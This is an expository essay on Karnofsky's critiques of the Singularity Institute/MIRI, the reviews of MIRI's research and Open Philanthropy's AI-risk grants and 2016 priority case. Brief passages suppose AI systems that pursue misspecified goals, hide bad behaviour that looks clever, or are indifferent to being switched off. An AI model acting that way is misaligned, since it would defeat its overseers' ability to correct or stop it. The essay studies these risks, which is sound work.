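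Like the supporters' argument from 2012, this justifies a low chance of success by pointing to a large reward. But a 10% chance differs from a one-in-a-million chance in an important practical way, because a funder who makes many 10% bets will eventually find out whether the odds were really 10%. A funder who makes 50 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 99.5% chance of at least one success. If each grant has a one-in-a-million chance, the funder has about a one-in-20,000 chance of any success, and will almost certainly see only failures whether the estimates were right or absurdly optimistic.

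People can therefore check hits-based giving, at least in principle. In December 2016 *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a post on a forum for people who want to give effectively, offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question. Karnofsky's own evidence was a handful of famous cases. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick had paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that such a list may leave out many forgotten failures.

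The 2011 formula doesn't rule out a 10% bet. It discounts an estimate for its error, and if a donor knows that the odds are exactly 10%, there is no error to discount. But donors hardly ever know the odds of a real grant that precisely, and nobody knew McCormick's. In the 2011 essay, Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell generally preferred strong evidence of a lot of good to weak evidence of far more. In 2016, Open Philanthropy said that it did not require strong evidence, seek a high probability of success or defer to expert opinion. Karnofsky said openly that these principles were very different from GiveWell's.

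Karnofsky could defend the change by saying that his prior had widened. If a few philanthropic projects have done thousands of times as much good as a typical one, s should be larger. With s = 10 instead of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 has an adjusted value of 5 instead of 0.1. Shulman had cited the Green Revolution against the narrow prior in 2011, so in this respect Karnofsky had moved towards his critics' position. He also replaced published evidence with another safeguard, the judgement of staff and advisers whom he trusted and who understood a field deeply. This may well reduce the error in an estimate, but it is harder for outsiders to check, and Karnofsky admitted that it could leave the funder listening mainly to friends who agreed with one another.

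### The chance of an accident

The 2016 case for AI did contain a figure of 10%. Open Philanthropy gave at least that chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. But this was not the chance that a grant would succeed, or even that anything would go wrong. Open Philanthropy attached no number to the chance of a catastrophic accident. For accidents over those 20 years, the probability that matters to a donor is roughly:

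P(AI arrives) × P(accident if it arrives) × share of the risk that the grants remove

If the first factor is 10%, the grants remove 1% of the risk, and an accident is 10% likely once the AI exists, the grants have a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If an accident is only 0.1% likely, the chance is one in a million. Both the published 10% and Karnofsky's statement two years earlier that AGI was overwhelmingly likely to be good are compatible with either accident probability. The defence that 10% is far from infinitesimal therefore applies to only one of the three factors.

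The comparison with venture capital is also weaker for grants to reduce AI risk. An investor can see which companies made money, but if there is no AI catastrophe, nobody can easily tell whether the grants prevented one or whether it was never going to happen. The grants also depend on the same beliefs about AI, so they may all fail together, and a funder who makes 50 of them doesn't have 50 independent chances.

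But a small probability doesn't by itself make a decision a case of Pascal's Mugging. People wear seat belts on trips where the chance of a fatal crash is far below one in 10,000, and nobody considers this a mistake in reasoning, because there are good statistics on crashes and seat belts. Karnofsky's 2014 standard required a robust estimate of the chance of an accident, but in 2016 there were no statistics on accidents with transformative AI, only arguments about how such systems might go wrong and the opinions of people who had studied them. A cluster thinker can give these some weight, particularly if people reached them separately, and put part of a budget into the problem. Open Philanthropy did this while continuing to fund other causes. Supporters of the Singularity Institute in 2012 had wanted more than this with a weaker case, because they thought the size of the stakes could make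 up for bad arguments and an unimpressive organization.

Karnofsky's defence holds, then, if he thought an accident was reasonably likely and had reasons for thinking so that didn't depend on how bad it would be. Readers could examine those reasons, but without a number they couldn't see how much the reasons had influenced him. In 2011 he had explained that he often left such numbers out because he would rather state an intuition openly than publish a formula that omitted most of what he knew. He recognized, though, that trusting one's gut can be "an excuse for going with what one wants to believe".

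## The Institute's track record, from 2012 to the later grants

Karnofsky also had to rely on his own judgement when he assessed the Institute as an organization. Donors to a bed net charity can look up trials of bed nets, and then mostly need to know that the charity delivers them. But nobody had made an AGI safe, so no earlier result could show that the Institute's approach worked, and its donors had to rely on its staff. Karnofsky wrote that he therefore had to put a lot of weight on the staff's general competence, though he knew this could seem personal or mean-spirited. He used only information that the Institute had made public.

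He also thought donors tend to be too optimistic about untested groups. The organizations they have heard of are mostly effective ones, so they imagine a new group achieving more than the average one does.

### The complaints of 2012

A LessWrong user reposted this part of Karnofsky's essay as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. Karnofsky's first complaint was about the Institute's writing. He had read a very large share of it and had never seen a clear response to any of his three main objections. Since one of the Institute's goals was to warn people about AI, he took the lack of a short, compelling case as a sign of poor general competence.

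Karnofsky also thought that such important claims, if argued well, should have won the Institute more impressive supporters. When he raised this in the February 2011 interview, the staff named Thiel and Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. Karnofsky hadn't known about Tallinn and said that talking to him might change his mind, which led to their conversation that May. In 2012 people were still citing Thiel, along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky had not seen either man endorse the Institute's specific views, and their talks at the Singularity Summit made him suspect that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety came from transparency and strong institutions.

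In the interview, Karnofsky had also said he wanted the staff to prove themselves by accomplishing something that many people had tried and few had managed, such as a patent or a commercial product. They answered that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had started to create a programming language called Flare and then decided it was the wrong problem. They were also wary of releasing anything that might help other people build an AGI before a Friendly one existed. Karnofsky suggested harmless fields such as speech recognition and translation. The staff's caution made sense if they had dangerous knowledge, but a donor can't tell a group that is holding back its discoveries from one that hasn't made any.

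By 2012 the Institute had published a strategic plan and monthly updates, which Karnofsky welcomed. But he found its goals either very basic, like designing a new website, or very vague, like publishing more papers. He saw this as resistance to feedback loops, the same fault he found in its plan for AGI.

Karnofsky thought testing mattered more because the Institute and its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. Supporters pointed him to Yudkowsky's Sequences. He had enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he said they didn't prove superior rationality, just as enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player don't prove that their author can play. He thought the best evidence would be major achievements, wealth or power. A group that wrongly believes it reasons better than everyone else can dismiss its critics as less rational instead of improving its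 arguments, and may hire only people who already agree with it. He thought the Institute showed signs of both problems.

Wealth and power are crude measures of rationality, because they also depend on luck and on whether someone wants them. But even one of the Institute's people wondered, in the comments under Karnofsky's post, whether they were rational in general or had merely escaped a few specific biases. This person suggested that running a small business for five years might be better training, because the owner quickly finds out about mistakes.

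Karnofsky also saw little connection between the Institute's goals and how its staff spent their time. In the 2011 interview they told him that Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition, and that Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books. Anna Salamon and Shulman were trying to publish the Institute's ideas in academic journals. A fellows programme, costing about $15,000 a month, brought in people for a few months at a time. The fellows were working on models of Friendliness, but also on why we see no signs of alien civilizations. The staff had no immediate plans for more money, although they thought a project to build a Friendly AGI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

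One LessWrong reader defended this mixture of activities, arguing that the Institute wanted to persuade people not to build dangerous machines, so building a movement directly advanced its goal, which wouldn't be true for an aid charity. Another replied that there was no evidence that anyone likely to build an AGI soon had changed their plans.

Karnofsky's last complaint was about the theft of $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, about 22% of its $541,080 budget that year. He thought that a loss this large in such a small organization was a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. He had also seen no satisfactory public explanation of the theft or the status of the legal case.

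He did praise the people he had met, who seemed sincere in wanting to help the world and cared more about being right than about being conventional or polite. He had a good impression of the new leaders and expected some improvement, but they had arrived too recently for him to judge the organization by them.

### Muehlhauser's reforms

Muehlhauser had joined as a research fellow in September 2011 and become executive director two months later. He agreed with most of the complaints about the Institute's past competence. In a comment under the post, he wrote that the Institute now had a donor database and a strategic plan. It had also consolidated its bank accounts, which three or four people checked regularly, and he gave most of the credit for that to Amy Willey, the chief operating officer.

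He had never managed anything before. To solve a problem, he read what experts said about it, asked people who had already solved it, and did what they recommended. Many of the reforms came straight from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. He wanted to say that the Institute had "tested every method except the method of trying" after he phoned its advisers and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

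The theft came up again under Muehlhauser's July reply. The board had known that reporting it would put donors off, but reported the theft anyway, partly because it thought it owed them honesty. Someone on the Institute's side had also read that an embezzler typically moves through many non-profits before one is willing to prosecute despite the embarrassment. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody.

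An accounting student who heard about the theft was shocked that no outside accountant audited the Institute's statements. Muehlhauser replied that he was hiring a bookkeeper to get the records ready for an audit, and that anyone who cared about this could donate specifically to pay for it. Yudkowsky added that the tax authority's standard called for outside accounting only for charities receiving at least $2 million a year in donations, and that the Institute had recently passed a tax audit. So it was probably no more careless than other charities of its size. But the new checks on its bank accounts were a better answer to Karnofsky because they made another theft harder.

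Yudkowsky claimed that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in previous years. If so, Karnofsky's advice to withhold money would have done harm. But Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, and pointed out that many of the changes had cost very little. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he couldn't run the organization himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. In his view, donations had kept the Institute going long enough for it to take a chance on Muehlhauser. One reader said that volunteer-led groups often take years to become professional, and had seen this happen at charities connected with Wikipedia. This partly defends the patient donors, but they could not have known that a competent director would turn up.

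One commenter drew a more damaging conclusion. The Institute had ignored the basic textbooks on running a non-profit, which is a well-understood subject, so it might also be ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Yudkowsky said that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, and that finding good mathematical problems was a different skill. The skills do differ, since plenty of good mathematicians would make poor managers. But that meant donors had to look for evidence of mathematical skill in the research itself, and by 2012 the Institute hadn't published much.

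Karnofsky thought the Institute's leaders held it to too low a standard. They seemed to believe it was enough to show that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that the Institute compared well with the other groups working on it. There were hardly any such groups, so a weak organization could have met that standard.

### The turn to mathematics

In 2013 the Institute renamed itself MIRI and made technical research its main activity. That October, Karnofsky arranged a meeting with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky because he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what it was. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript of the meeting, Muehlhauser gives several reasons for the move to technical research. Nobody else was going to do it, and he expected to learn things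 from it that he couldn't learn by thinking about strategy alone. It also attracted more able people and got more attention from academics. Other groups had taken over building a community and teaching rationality, which dealt with Karnofsky's complaint about activities remote from the mission.

Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AGI itself or to produce research for everyone, whether work on its technical problems would be useful in either case, and whether it was attracting the right people. Yudkowsky had never expected much from giving results to a careless team that was about to destroy the world. He thought a project had to take safety seriously from the start, though it didn't have to be MIRI's own. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design very differently from software that only has to solve a problem efficiently.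 He also said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which was not the kind of system MIRI was working on.

Steinhardt wasn't convinced that designers had to build safety in from the ground up, and thought they could add it later if researchers had done more technical work on safety beforehand. He also doubted that mathematicians were the best people for the job. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AGI could include a hypothetical Google system that saw about as well as a person but used statistical methods nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said yes, as long as the learning algorithm itself was well understood and the system only reported what it saw. He was much more worried about using such methods in the part of a machine that chooses its actions, and especially in any part that rewrites its own code.

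They also disagreed about testing. If someone drew 1,000 balls at random from a barrel and none was faulty, Yudkowsky would trust the next one. But he argued that a policy that has worked 10,000 times in a simulation may fail on its first day in the real world, because the conditions are different, and he thought the step to superintelligence would change them even more. Steinhardt answered that the human brain copes well with damage and new surroundings because no single part makes its decisions, and that an AI that blindly repeated whatever had worked before wouldn't function very well anyway.

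Amodei and Steinhardt had held doubts for years by the time they helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI's research. The other two technical advisers were Christopher Olah, who worked on machine learning, and Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was the most sympathetic to it of the four.

### Twelve reviewers and five results

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the past 18 months and reviewed five of them. All five came from MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda, its highly theoretical work on how a reliable reasoner should think. The selection favoured newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, because a grant would pay for more hires like them. Two of the four advisers read each of the four written papers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Each paper had two of these reviewers except one, for which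 Open Philanthropy found only one qualified person. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The review ended with a day of discussion among the staff and advisers.

Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty. Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π, for example, and a sensible person would say there is a one-in-ten chance that it is a 7. But mathematics already determines the digit, so standard probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1. MIRI wanted a theory that would permit a one-in-ten answer and keep related claims consistent, so that the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1. MIRI thought any AGI would face such questions constantly, for instance when it had to guess what a long computation would produce.

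The remaining paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about a program that has to check its successor. The mathematician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent, sufficiently powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency, so a program can't simply verify that a new version using the same logic is trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar built a hierarchy of slightly different systems. A program with *n* levels of trust can approve a successor with *n* − 1 levels, which can approve one with *n* − 2, and so on until the levels run out. They implemented this in HOL, an existing system for checking proofs by computer.

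In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of this paper called its results an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on real software that updates itself. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected future AI to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems.

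The other two published papers did worse. *Inductive Coherence* described a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve those probabilities with more computing time. One outside reviewer complained that the method was extremely slow and gave users no way to tell how close an early answer was to the final one. An adviser objected that the paper was about making a reasoner eventually perfect, whereas a system that misses some patterns can be perfectly safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately.

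*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* was about learning to make predictions when the correct answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proofs that could probably be fixed, and thought it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in a problem that comes from having too little. This reviewer estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. The other outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two.

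Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. Its advisers compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risk, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less sure about the agenda's value than about the progress, because some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be very useful. The outside reviewers had no history with MIRI, and except on the HOL paper they were about as unimpressed as the advisers, so the advisers' old doubts are less likely to explain the result.

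### MIRI's answer

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that neither of the two weaker papers was very interesting by itself. One gave a method that respected the logical relations between claims, and the other a method for noticing statistical patterns in them. He thought the important discovery was that the simplest versions of the two methods didn't fit together. Attempts to combine them had led to a much more general theory, logical induction. Logical induction was the fifth result in the review, and only Dewey and Christiano had assessed it, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

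He also said that MIRI didn't expect anyone to build a practical AGI out of theorem provers. Its researchers used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for it, and they wanted to understand sound reasoning before they dealt with messier systems. Real machines would use rules of thumb, but rules that approximate a method that doesn't work probably won't work well either. He thought he disagreed with the advisers mainly about two things. He expected it to be much harder to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he had more hope that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first.

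Soares had sent his predictions to Open Philanthropy before the reviews began. These were his probabilities for the verdicts of the outside reviewers:

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL paper | 10% | 65% | 25% |

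He correctly predicted that most of the reviews would be lukewarm, but he gave the HOL paper, which got the best review, only a 10% chance of a good one. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. When the reviewer questioned the paper's proofs, he conceded that one was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If this is true, a lukewarm review is weak evidence. Suppose that a paper has an 80% chance of an unenthusiastic review if it contains real progress, and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Someone who starts at even odds and then sees such a review should still think that there is a 46% chance of real progress:

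0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 0.46

Yudkowsky went further in an email he wrote before the reviews, arguing that progress in AI safety mostly consists of clearer ideas, not difficult proofs. For example, he said it is easy to joke that people should be afraid to hold an AI's off switch, but much harder to see that no one knows how to design an AI that doesn't care whether they press it. He expected the techniques that eventually work to have very simple cores, and thought reviewers who hadn't spent years on the problem would say they could have thought of them too. He saw a complicated MIRI proof as a sign that its researchers were still confused.

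He may have been right about how such ideas develop, but donors still faced the problem Karnofsky had described in 2012. If experts can't recognize progress, outsiders have to rely on MIRI's own opinion of its work. Soares hoped the work would become easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving its problems or failing to. Dewey's 100 hours and the advisers' discussions with MIRI's staff went well beyond a quick reading, but Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced that the research was valuable.

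### A grant in spite of the reviews

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget of roughly $2 million. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but decided against it because it had doubts about MIRI's research. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant so far.

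Open Philanthropy's first reason for giving MIRI any money was that the reviewers might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the subject for years when few others did, and Christiano, who had thought about it for longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also expected the money to bring more technical people into the field without drawing them away from the leading AI companies, where it guessed they would do more good. It saw some value in an unusually pessimistic group that would look for ways standard approaches could fail. MIRI had also just begun a second research agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, which might turn out better. A small part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

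Open Philanthropy was also rewarding MIRI for its past work. It believed MIRI had been among the first to describe the value alignment problem in detail, starting in 2001, and its staff and advisers generally agreed MIRI deserved some support for this. The credit covers much of the period when, according to Karnofsky, the Institute had failed to argue its case clearly. The two judgements are compatible, because someone can notice an important problem early and explain it badly. MIRI had also given substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, the rationality-training group it was spinning off in 2012. Karnofsky asked at the time what such work had to do with AI, but by 2016 the centre was also an Open Philanthropy grantee.

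Some of the old complaints remained. MIRI still had little contact with mainstream academia, and only one recent hire had much practical experience of machine learning. In 2016 Karnofsky and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's odd and undiplomatic communication had often made the AI researchers whose help it needed more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. Karnofsky's fear in 2012 had been that the Institute would increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

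By then they considered AI risk an outstanding cause, but they were still unconvinced by MIRI's main work. The cause still affected the decision about MIRI, because when a field is important and has few full-time workers, a funder has more reason to support an organization that might be useful and to accept a larger chance that it isn't. The grant was therefore a much weaker endorsement than MIRI's history with Karnofsky might suggest. Open Philanthropy said it could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude. It was likely to renew the grant after a year, but to continue after two it would need a stronger case for the research or some other new achievement.

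### The larger grants of 2017 to 2020

Open Philanthropy renewed its grant early, in October 2017, awarding MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or two and a half times as much per year as before. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that the main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and considered outstanding in the field. Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical, but it now had a more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".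 It had also made several more grants in the field, so it was less worried that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

One enthusiastic review can matter more than several lukewarm ones. With the same illustrative figures as before, an enthusiastic review has a 20% chance if the progress is real and a 5% chance if it isn't, so someone who starts at even odds should think real progress is 80% likely after seeing one. But a funder who consults enough experts will eventually find an enthusiast even for poor work, so the review counts for less if Open Philanthropy asked many people. Open Philanthropy had good reason not to let the review completely outweigh its advisers, and it said it wouldn't normally have given any lab a comparable grant because of one such review.

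A separate grant of $150,000 helped programmers and other technical people who were thinking of moving into AI safety. As Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* describes it, MIRI planned to offer them stipends, structure and guidance. The other four grants were for general support:

| Awarded | Amount | Term | Main basis for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
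| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Value of MIRI's other contributions, despite doubts about its research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Positive review of logical induction, and less fear of over-endorsing MIRI |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Combined judgement of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Combined judgement of a committee |

With the retraining grant, the total is $14,756,250.

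In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a new grant on top of its existing support, and it increased that grant in November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) cites no new evidence about the research. Open Philanthropy saw the basic arguments for and against much as before, and it set the amount by combining the judgements of the members of its committee for effective altruism support. It gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant nearly three times as large. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with the second half of the 2019 money, it would receive $4.38 million a year for two years, or about 60% of its expected budget.

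MIRI's announcement credited $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who planned to give alongside Open Philanthropy. After prosecutors charged Delo, Open Philanthropy dropped the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said in an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019) that it had never received money from Delo and that its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had paid for everything.

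Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in the same year that MIRI announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. A funder that practises hits-based giving expects most of its grants to fail, so the failure doesn't prove that funding MIRI was a mistake. But on the later grant pages, Open Philanthropy didn't say how likely the committee had thought success was, or how much of the money was for MIRI's research and how much for its other contributions. It had explained its reasoning about the $500,000 grant in great detail, but it gave outsiders far less information about the largest grant, which was fifteen times the size.

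## The 2016 decision to make AI risk a top priority

Before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it had decided to spend more senior staff time on AI risk that year than on any other cause. The decision followed one experimental grant and about two years of reading and interviews.

### From a brief look to a priority

GiveWell Labs became interested in AI while investigating global catastrophic risks. The stakes looked high, and few philanthropists seemed to be paying attention. Karnofsky and his colleagues already knew the arguments for worrying, so they first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had hardly engaged with those arguments. In the months after the January 2014 discussion with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, they interviewed Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who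 co-wrote a leading AI textbook. They then paused because the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run non-profit, was planning a conference on the subject for January 2015.

In March 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project named AI a priority within its work on catastrophic risks. It published its reasons that August in a cause report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, now online under the name Coefficient Giving. The staff called the report a shallow investigation, a brief look to decide whether a subject deserves a longer one. They thought people might lose control of an AI that pursued a badly specified goal, or might use AI for war and social control. They concluded that extreme uncertainty, a plausible danger and very large stakes together favoured preparing for the danger. This was close to the reasoning Karnofsky had rejected from the Institute's supporters,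 because the staff didn't say how probable a danger had to be to count as plausible.

The staff also had trouble interpreting an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". They saw reason for concern if the signatories were worried about losing control of AI, but also if the signatories had barely thought about it, since that meant the people best placed to examine the danger weren't doing so. Each inference is reasonable, but the letter did little to test the staff's conclusion, because they would have drawn it whatever the signatories believed.

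The experimental grant went to FLI. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and it planned to spend about $6 million of it on a first call for proposals. Nearly 300 teams applied. Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help and decided that $6 million would leave good projects unfunded. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The extra money also let FLI fund projects that lasted only one or two years and still use all of Musk's money, which it had to spend evenly over three years.

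The call funded 37 projects, including one at MIRI, one on keeping weapons under human control, and three on how an AI could learn people's preferences by watching them. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the projects but noticed that some areas of current research, such as deep learning, were under-represented. This gap was awkward because Karnofsky's case for urgency a year later rested mainly on progress in deep learning. Some strong teams from leading institutions had also withdrawn between rounds, possibly because FLI had advised finalists to ask for less than $100,000.

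### At least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky published that case in May 2016, in two main posts. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained what kind of AI he had in mind and when it might arrive. Since people could disagree about whether a transition was comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, he added a more detailed definition of transformative AI, which a system could meet in any of three ways:

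- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of all wages.
- It could itself be the main cause of the transition, for example as a system of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

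Unlike the AGI debated in 2012, transformative AI could lack many human abilities, as long as it was good enough at something important. This wider definition partly addresses Karnofsky's earlier objection that the Institute's scenario required too many things to be true at once, because AI could be transformative in more ways than it could be an AGI. But it also weakens the link to catastrophe. Karnofsky wrote that only some kinds of transformative AI could plausibly cause a globally catastrophic accident, so the probability of developing transformative AI is higher than the probability of developing one of those kinds.

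His estimate of "at least 10%" within 20 years meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at a figure that high, and highly confident it would arrive at 1% or more.

Expert surveys supported the estimate, but Karnofsky gave them little weight. In the 2014 survey he considered most useful, researchers gave the year by which they expected a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. Their dates might also be too early, because people who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late, because they may have overlooked how fast the field was growing. Estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power were even less useful, since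 matching it would not provide the necessary software.

He relied mainly on long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt about whether AI needed many specialized insights or only a few general ones. Dewey, who had helped run FLI's call for proposals, compiled a survey of recent progress, which suggested that a few general insights would be enough. In a standard test of image recognition, the best system in 2010 missed the right label in all five of its guesses for 28.2% of the images. By 2015 the figure was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. On one set of recorded telephone conversations, transcription errors fell from about 24% with an older method in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. A single system had learned to play many Atari video games about as well as people do, without being specially tuned for each game. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's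 best Go players, in four games out of five.

Deep learning had contributed to all of these results. Dewey's list left out Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!*, one of Karnofsky's main examples in 2012, because the advisers didn't think it had impressed or surprised academic researchers as much.

The three advisers and three other early-career researchers then listed the "core open problems", the important kinds of reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that any of the problems would take decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought deep learning and perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough. Together, the six researchers' views suggested a chance of 10% or more.

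This is thin evidence for such an important number. Anyone could check the image-recognition scores, but the list of open problems and the discussions connecting the scores to the forecast were unpublished. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three advisers were close friends, fairly junior, and not a representative sample. He also said he didn't expect the post to convince outsiders.

He could answer the charge that he had given in to Pascal's Mugging. Unlike the supporters he had criticized, he had investigated, and he could have arrived at a lower figure if the list of problems had been longer or the advisers more doubtful. He also gave at most a 5% chance to two other predictions that a layman might find equally likely: that within 20 years meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat, and that an extremely effective drug against a broad range of cancers would reach the market.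 So he wasn't giving 10% to everything he couldn't rule out. But his forecast depended so heavily on six people that a mistake they all shared would have made it wrong too.

### What could go wrong

In the second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky argued for making the cause a priority. He judged it by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause: importance, neglectedness and tractability.

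He expected AI to do much more good than harm, whether or not it became transformative, but he thought misuse or an accident could lead to a global catastrophe. If AI greatly speeds up the invention of powerful technologies, a dictator or a terrorist group could use them to do nearly limitless and perhaps permanent damage. An accident could happen if a capable system pursues the goal its programmers wrote down instead of the one they meant, or fails to detect that its surroundings have changed since training. People may not catch the problem, because bad behaviour can look like clever behaviour and may appear only in complicated real situations. Companies or countries that are racing each other may not take the time to look for it.

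Karnofsky also worried about lost jobs and greater inequality, but gave them a lower priority because he expected them to develop gradually, be less extreme, and receive more attention from others.

Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would try to prevent one. His case for the importance of AI risk therefore depended on the size of the stakes. He thought they were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's work on American policy that they more than made up for a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive within 20 years. He could think of no other development that was as likely, as transformative and as uncertain in its effects.

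The 20-year period affected how high a priority AI should be, but not whether Open Philanthropy should work on it. Karnofsky believed that philanthropy often takes decades to pay off because its main contribution is to help new fields grow, and by that standard 20 years was urgent. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI in that time was negligible, he would still have made AI risk a focus area, but with less of the staff's attention.

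### Who was already working on it

The case for neglectedness was easier to check. The cause report had listed five organizations with an interest in AI risk, three of them too new to have budget figures. The other two, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each spent about $1 million a year. OpenAI's funders alone had committed $1 billion to AI research. Karnofsky found little overlap between the people who worked on AI risk and those with substantial experience of machine learning, and he wanted leading researchers to take over much of the thinking about safety.

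Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a non-profit that said it would address the risks itself. Several companies and many academics had also expressed an interest, so the field, though small, might not stay small without Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky acknowledged that the companies might do all the relevant work and make his own plans unnecessary.

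### Something to work on now

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than 100 years away and research on the safety of a machine that nobody can describe might be wasted. By 2016 he thought researchers could usefully start on several problems, such as designing systems that learn people's values instead of following a hand-written rule, avoid unnecessary side effects, recognize unfamiliar situations, or reason in ways people can understand. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper with more examples.

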